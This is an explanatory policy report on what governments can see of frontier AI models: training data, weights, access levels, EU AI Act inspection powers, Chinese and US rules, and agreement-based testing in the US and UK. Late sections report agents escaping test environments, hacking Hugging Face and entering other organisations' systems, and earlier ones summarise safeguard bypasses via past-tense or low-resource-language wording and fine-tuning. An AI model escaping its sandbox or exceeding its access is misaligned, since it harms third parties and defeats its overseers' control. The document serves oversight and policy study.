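# Government access to the training data, architecture and edge-case behaviour of AI models

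## What must a government see to oversee an AI model?

Government oversight of AI largely concerns general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and code and can then write, answer questions, produce software or operate a computer. To oversee such a model, an authority has to find out what it can do, whether its safeguards work and whether its developer describes it accurately. Private companies build and run the frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, and hold most of the evidence about them.

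Building a copy of a model to study is rarely an option. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than independent researchers can afford. A government with the money would still need the developer's data and methods to reproduce the same model.

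### Four terms and the questions behind them

Training data is the text, images, code and other examples from which a model learns, including those developers use to refine it later. This data affects whether the model has had the chance to learn something dangerous. Researchers have shown that filtering out material on biological threats can keep a model from learning about them, so an inspector who knows what the developer filtered out has a better idea of where to test.

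A model's architecture consists of its components, their size and how information passes between them. Most current models are transformers, networks with a mechanism that picks out the most relevant parts of an input. Knowing the architecture helps an inspector work out which component produced a given answer. Some developers route requests among several models or sub-networks, and a test that reaches only one of them is weak evidence about the others.

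A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that together with its architecture determine what it does. An inspector who has the weights can test whether the model still has an ability that it normally refuses to use. This matters in practice because a little further training on harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusals.

An edge case is a rare or unusual situation in which a model may not behave as it does in ordinary use. Testing edge cases shows whether the safeguards hold outside the conditions in which the developer tried them. Testers have bypassed safeguards by writing a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that is scarce in the training data.

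### One model, from raw data to release

To build a new model, a company's staff and contractors first collect data, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust the mix of topics and sources. This work produces the dataset, the filtering rules, lists of excluded websites and perhaps an estimate of how much unwanted material got through. The developer holds nearly all of this and usually discloses little, partly to protect trade secrets and security, though secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

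The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and adjust the weights. Engineers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which later allow an inspector to see when an ability appeared. The run also produces logs, records of computing use and documents on the architecture. The developer holds these too, although if it rents its chips, the provider will normally have some usage records.

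The developer then fine-tunes the model. Staff train it further on chosen examples, reward the answers that people prefer and teach it to refuse dangerous requests, then test it and adjust it again. This stage may reveal the most to a safety inspector, because the developer now has the safety training examples, the results of its internal tests, and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It may also have a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Outside testers sometimes receive part of this material before release, and the public gets a summary.

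Companies also use models internally, sometimes before any customer can. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that do sensitive jobs inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. They want developers to report how long these models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews and how the company has tested its monitoring. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which facts a developer must give. Closer scrutiny would probably reveal a good deal. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems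 and found several new vulnerabilities.

At release, the model becomes one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anyone can now question the system, but filters may stand between the user and the model. The developer and the businesses that build on the model keep the logs of real use, which are the fullest record of its behaviour. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases*, a 2026 study of disputes over AI, treats such logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice. With an open-weight release, anyone can also download the weights, but the developer need not release the training data.

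Oversight can also draw on a company's organisational record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes board minutes, approval emails, decision logs and staff interviews among the sources an auditor might use. An inspector who wants to know whether a company followed its own release rules will learn more from these than from the model.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for the kinds of access an inspector can have come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and security, and added outside-the-box access.

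With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. She might ask for help with a computer intrusion in two hundred different wordings and count the refusals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. If the model refuses but a compliant answer was almost as likely, she can see this from one query, when it might otherwise have taken many repetitions to discover.

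White-box access is full access to a model's weights and internal activity, including the ability to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. A black-box tester can compare the answers that self-declared conservatives and liberals receive. A white-box tester can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If a classifier cannot use that activity to tell the groups apart, the tester has stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

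Outside-the-box access covers the data, code, documents, logs and internal test results from a model's development and use. For instance, researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked.

This last kind of access is independent of white-box access. An inspector may have all of a model's weights without knowing what is in the dataset, or may have read all the documents without being able to run a test. Brundage and colleagues do count training data as part of white-box access, but because usage varies, a claim that an institute "had white-box access" does not by itself establish that anyone there saw the data.

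Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests partly on logical grounds. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot prove that a model has no failures, although it can prove that a failure exists by producing one. Knowledge of the model's internal computations could in principle provide some of the missing assurance, but the researchers acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is an open problem. Experiments are needed to show how much deeper access helps in practice.

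### Depth, information and time

An inspector with deep access to a model for three days may learn less than one with shallow access for two months. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats model access, model information and evaluation time as separate dimensions. Model information covers the training data, how the developer set up the deployed system, its internal evaluations and its safety measures. Time matters because rushed testers rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that go wrong. The European Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

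They combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries to the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; its written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the inspector's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Internal activity and training signals; retraining towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
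| Information | Topics the developer excluded from the training data; standing instructions to the model; assertions about internal tests; a description of the safeguards | Tool configurations and settings; detailed test methods; nothing more on training data | A breakdown of the datasets and how the developer filtered them; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

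Fine-tuning on the inspector's own data counts as grey-box access in this scheme, whereas Casper and colleagues put it under white-box.

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could help an unskilled attacker break into a water company's control system. In ordinary use the model declines to help. At AL1 the inspectors switch off the filters and use the helpful-only version, which cooperates but gives poor advice. After four weeks they can report that the methods they tried produced no serious help, but they cannot tell whether the model is incapable of better advice or their questions were too weak to draw it out.

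At AL2 they fine-tune the model on a few hundred worked examples of network intrusion, and its advice becomes competent. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability. They can also read the filters' responses, and they find wordings of the original request that the filters treat as harmless.

At AL3 they study the model's internal activity for signs that it underperforms on tests, and read the breakdown of the training data. The breakdown shows that the developer removed intrusion manuals in English but missed those in several other languages. When they rewrite their tests in those languages, the original model, with no fine-tuning, gives competent advice. They would have had little reason to test in those languages without the breakdown.

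Charnock and colleagues concede that the levels describe what was known in January 2026 and may not match what developers grant in private. They intend AL1 as the minimum under the European Code, but its 20 days are already more than some testers have received. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more. They judged that companies could provide AL2 access. AL3's white-box methods had been useful on open models, but outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed one.

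### Who is looking

Giving a public authority access to information is different from publishing it. A list of wordings that defeat a safety filter, for example, is useful to an attacker as well as an inspector. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so publication alone cannot justify trust in a developer. For internal use of models, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. The drawback is that people who see only the summary have to rely on the authority's competence, and independent researchers cannot check its work.

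Authorities also differ in what they can do when a company refuses them access. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has legal powers to demand information. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), test models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to disclose anything. These agreements can still give the institutes extensive access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes non-public versions of their safety filters. The government testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

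### Three obstacles

A government may fail to learn what it wants to know about a model because it has no right to see the information. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how the model performed on internal tests, and they can often keep this to themselves. A law or contract can require them to share it with the government.

A government may have the right to examine a model but lack the capacity. Reading a dataset of trillions of examples and running enough tests to catch a rare failure both take staff, software and computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats the number of queries and the available computing power as resources separate from model access. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and that the most demanding kinds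 cost several million dollars a year.

Even with full access and ample resources, a government may also be unable to settle a question about a model because no method exists for doing so. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Solving this problem requires research, which new inspection powers would not provide.

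In the water-company case, if the developer forbids fine-tuning, a statute could solve the problem. If the institute is allowed to fine-tune the model but lacks the chips and experienced staff, it needs a budget. Even with everything on the AL3 list, inspectors could not rule out that an unusual phrase would unlock the model's help, because nobody has a procedure that could do so for a frontier model.

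## What can governments demand by law?

Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act probably gives officials the strongest right to examine a general-purpose model against its developer's wishes. China requires companies to explain their data and algorithms, while California and New York mainly require reports on risk. A bill in the US Congress would go further than any of these on training data.

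The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies, which it calls "providers", that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

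The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of these advanced models. The AI Office should therefore learn of a model before the public does. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

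### From a written request to a recall

An inquiry normally begins with a written request. In the Commission's current edition of the Act, Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand.

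If the answers leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* permits this on two grounds:

- The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.
- The AI Office is investigating systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

The Office can investigate systemic risk without first trying a request for information, but only for models in the advanced group. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it must try a request first. Before evaluating any model, it must also consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

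Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to correct a breach, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company risks such a fine for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum fine is therefore the same for hiding evidence as for breaking the underlying rules, which removes one reason to withhold information.

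The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach. In an ordinary case, the company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. A request for documents or for access to a model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

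### What an evaluation can open up

Article 92 is brief about what inspectors may see. It mentions APIs (the interfaces through which software sends queries to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the detail. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

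Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies the tools, components and conditions of access and the time limit for providing it. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction
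- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The list ranges from black-box to white-box access. With access to the hosting infrastructure, inspectors could see which filters are applied between a user and the model, or whether the system passes some requests to a different model. The reference to employees is the broadest item, because it makes the most access inspectors can get depend on what the company does in practice. If its engineers work with a helpful-only version, the Commission has a good argument that its inspectors may use that version too. The list is also open-ended, because it sets out what access "may include", and a decision could name something else.

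The Commission can set minimum requirements for the model's speed and the number of requests it handles, which matters for evaluations that run hundreds of thousands of test queries. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A company that offered an API but limited it to a few queries a minute would have trouble meeting this standard.

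The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The provider could otherwise use the logs to learn which weaknesses the inspectors suspect, and to train the model on the test questions so that it passes the next round without becoming any safer.

The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This may be useful, because people with experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working with the companies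 that build them. Providers can object that an expert is not independent, and experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security.

Article 2 does not set a minimum length for an evaluation, so the time available will depend on each decision. It also does not mention fine-tuning. Inspectors who hold the weights are technically able to fine-tune the model, but a careful decision would explicitly allow it, to avoid a dispute with the provider during the evaluation.

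### Training data comes through the documents

Training data is not on the list in Article 2. For most purposes the Commission has to rely on what the provider writes about it.

The most important source is the technical documentation that Article 53 requires and Annex XI of the Act describes. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods and the computing power used. The provider also has to describe the type and origin of the data, how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and the number of data points and their main characteristics, as well as its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. For models with systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results and a description of any red-teaming.

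According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the material that the AI Office can obtain under Article 91 includes technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. The provider writes all of these, so an official who reads how a company says it filtered its data cannot check that description against the data.

In the water-company case, officials might learn from the technical documentation that the developer had removed only the English manuals, if the filters were described for each language. If the documentation listed only "material on computer intrusion" as removed, officials would have to ask a follow-up question, which Article 91 allows if the answer is necessary to assess compliance. A provider that had never measured how well its filters worked in other languages could truthfully reply that it did not know.

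The legal texts arguably allow the Commission to demand the dataset itself. Article 91 refers to "any additional information", and the implementing regulation obliges a provider to give access to all the elements of a model that are needed for an evaluation. Employee-level access may also include the storage where the data is kept.

The EU AI Act may not entitle the Commission to training data. Both of its provisions on access concern the model, and a dataset is something the developer used to make the model. The drafters also named data explicitly in the rules for high-risk systems, where they wanted inspectors to have it. A request for a sample that answers a specific question about compliance seems much easier to defend than a request for the whole dataset. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and the courts have not yet settled whether they cover datasets.

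### Stronger data rights over high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" by their use, not by the power of the underlying model. The category includes systems that help select job applicants, decide on credit or support the police, as well as AI in regulated products. A fairly simple program can therefore be high-risk, while a frontier model on its own is not.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most of these systems. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets that the provider used to develop the system. Where appropriate, the access can be remote and subject to security safeguards. To obtain source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based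 on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

An inspector of a recruitment tool can ask for the data sets but gets the source code only as a last resort. This is almost the reverse of the order for general-purpose models, where an inspector of a frontier model can ask for the source code and weights but has no express right to the data sets.

The gap closes only partly when a company builds a high-risk system on a frontier model. Suppose a recruitment firm buys a model from a large developer and adapts it using 50,000 past job applications. The authority can demand those applications from the firm, but not the trillions of words used to train the original model, because the firm never had them.

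These rights will have little practical effect for some time, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements they help to enforce. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

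The AI Office has a separate inspection power that may matter sooner. The Office itself supervises AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model would probably be one such system. During an inspection, officials can interview people and visit the company's premises, according to Mondaq. Interviews could provide evidence that model access cannot, such as why a team released a product after a worrying test result.

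### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office spent its first year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still calls these its preferred first tool. Wilson Sonsini expect the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers in reserve for cases they do not resolve.

The first formal requests for information went out in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead recipients, because a "simple" request creates no obligation to reply when it concerns AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply what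 the Commission asks for.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said these requests covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions were about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

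The question about break-outs arose because OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to sort out their own problems. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also reminded them of the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, and that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents.

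OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' reporting. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" both firms. Under the implementing regulation, however, the Commission can request information before opening formal proceedings, and it had not opened any.

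The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits any power to demand information, because a developer cannot hand over records of events it has not noticed.

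The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. They also covered how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Another question was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

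In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models over these incidents, four months after its powers took effect.

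### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission also has weaker grounds for demanding access to a model during development, when it is easiest to change.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official gave the press a different reading. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading preserves the exemption's purpose by keeping harmless experiments exempt, but it makes a developer's duties depend on an accident.

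Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger legal basis. It requires developers of advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The same companies already have models on the European market. Officials can therefore ask about testing as part of the companies' duty to manage risk, without claiming that the Act governs every experiment. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

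The law is similarly uncertain for models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the Act as covering a system that its developer puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. They also find that the documentation for internal systems is less detailed. A company must produce a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market, but for an internal system the main document is the company's general safety framework. Providers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

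### Can Brussels carry out the tests?

A legal right to a model's weights is useful only to an authority that can analyse them. Asked about the Commission's capacity after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Those 40 people have to cover every provider of advanced models and handle the documents, dialogues and incident reports.

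The Commission is adding to this capacity by building its own secure test environments, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

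In November, three civil society groups called for faster action in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The request for verification addresses the main weakness in current practice, which is that the Commission has so far asked developers about incidents they investigated themselves.

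### China's duty to explain

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 19 requires providers being inspected to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labelling the data and how their algorithms work. They must also give any necessary technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

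This provision is more explicit about training data than Article 91 of the AI Act, but the duty is still to explain. The phrase "data support" may allow officials to ask for samples or to see the dataset, but the text does not mention weights or give officials the full access to data sets that Article 74 of the AI Act provides for high-risk systems.

Article 17 also requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of application and the company's self-assessment report. A public chatbot will normally fall into this category, so the state has at least a basic file on each one. A technical standard sets out how companies should sample their training data for the security assessment.

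This system has a different purpose from the European rules for advanced models. The Interim Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material that threatens state power or national unity, discriminates or violates privacy. An assessment against these requirements can show how a chatbot answers political questions but provide little information about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which can exclude a company's internal models. The authorities can order the suspension of a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

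### American states ask for reports

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also bars developers from making materially false statements about these risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

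None of this lets an official inspect a model. Kwon and Casper point out that California receives confidential summaries of risk rather than the underlying evaluation data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. An official who reads that a model poses a low cyber risk cannot rerun the test or see which questions the company left out. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and their reports may be the state's best chance of discovering that a summary is wrong. The statute also does not define some terms that determine its reach, such as "extensively".

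New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register, so the state will know which companies the law covers, but Kwon and Casper note that registration does not identify the systems a company uses internally. They also found no whistleblower protections in the act and, again, no independent verification. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

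California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would have given any access in exchange for that defence, not under a legal order, and the certifying body would have examined the model instead of the state.

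### The federal bill that names data and weights

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above a threshold of computing power. Developers would have to provide, on request, code, training data, weights and detailed information about architecture and training. They could not deploy a covered model without taking part, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

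Of the laws and bills discussed here, only this one expressly names both the training data and the weights of frontier models. It would therefore settle the question the European texts leave open. An inspector who suspected a gap in the developer's filters could look in the dataset instead of asking the developer to describe it.

Kwon and Casper identify a serious weakness in the bill. It is enforced only when a company releases a system externally, so models kept in-house have no effective oversight, however capable they are. The government could request code, data and weights, but it would first have to know which company to ask, and there is no outward sign that a purely internal model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their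 trial protocols before testing begins.

The bill was still a proposal in January 2026. Without it, the federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, as the United Kingdom does.

### The legal position by jurisdiction

In the table, "compulsory" means the law requires a developer to provide something, either routinely or when an authority asks for it. "Absent" means the law does not expressly provide for access.

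| Jurisdiction | Training data | Architecture | Weights | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Compulsory description; Article 2 does not name the dataset | Compulsory documentation; source code if the Commission orders access | Compulsory if the Commission orders access | Compulsory if either ground in Article 92 applies |
| EU: high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Compulsory access to data sets | Compulsory documentation; source code as a last resort | Absent | Compulsory; authorities can test and audit |
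| China: services to the public | Compulsory explanation | Compulsory explanation of algorithms, plus a filing for services that can influence opinion | Absent | Compulsory security assessment for services that can influence opinion |
| California: SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory summaries of the developer's own assessments; no state testing |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory summaries of the developer's own assessments; no state testing |
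| US federal government: current practice | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| US federal government: Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Would be compulsory on request | Would be compulsory on request | Would be compulsory on request | Would be compulsory before deployment |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

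## What do governments get when access depends on agreement?

The United States and the United Kingdom both run government laboratories that test frontier models, but neither laboratory can order a developer to cooperate. In 2026 they got access by agreement to some of the most capable models in the world, often before release and, in the American case, with safeguards removed. That year the EU waited more than three months for access to one such model, and the US government asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until it had examined them itself.

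### What the American centre receives

The American laboratory belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in President Trump's second term, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

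In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the agreements, officials can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. The centre had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years, and it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The number is hard to interpret because the centre did not break it down by model, length or kind of access. A short check of a released chatbot and a month of testing an unreleased model could each count as one evaluation.

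Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. These models let officials measure how much help an attacker could get after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights.

The announcement does not mention weights, architecture or training data. On the public evidence, CAISI has at least black-box access to a less restricted model, which Charnock and colleagues include in their lowest access level, AL1. AL1 also includes information and time, but how much of either CAISI gets is not public.

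The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A private evaluator would struggle to match this. An official who knows from secret intelligence how a hostile state attacks power grids can test a model on those methods without revealing them to the public or, perhaps, to the developer.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent head

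The centre has few resources for this work. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, the centre's whole budget would pay for between 16 and 33 limited audits a year, with nothing left for research, standards or management. An evaluation of one dangerous ability is narrower than an audit and should cost less, so the centre can do more of them. It could afford very few of the most demanding audits.

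Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director to resign within days of his arrival. Some officials blamed the request on the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had previously worked, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

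In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models internally. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, but publication had not resumed by November.

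Without published reports, other governments and independent researchers can no longer use the centre's findings. Readers also lose a check on the centre itself, because they cannot see which tests its evaluators ran or object if the tests were too easy.

The White House has taken closer control of the centre's staff. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

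Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither group has much evidence so far, and while the findings stay secret, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone changed them.

La Nación contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The American centre runs comparable tests on AI models, but only when developers provide them.

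### Thirty days and no veto

The executive order that led to the publishing halt dates from 2 June 2026. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that federal agencies had 60 days to set up a review framework, including classified tests of advanced cyber abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give federal evaluators up to 30 days with it before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

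Every step is voluntary for the developer, which need not ask for a decision or provide access afterwards, and can release the model before the evaluators have finished. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* points out that officials also cannot use the framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would roughly meet the European Code of Practice's standard of 20 business days. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days would also be within its terms.

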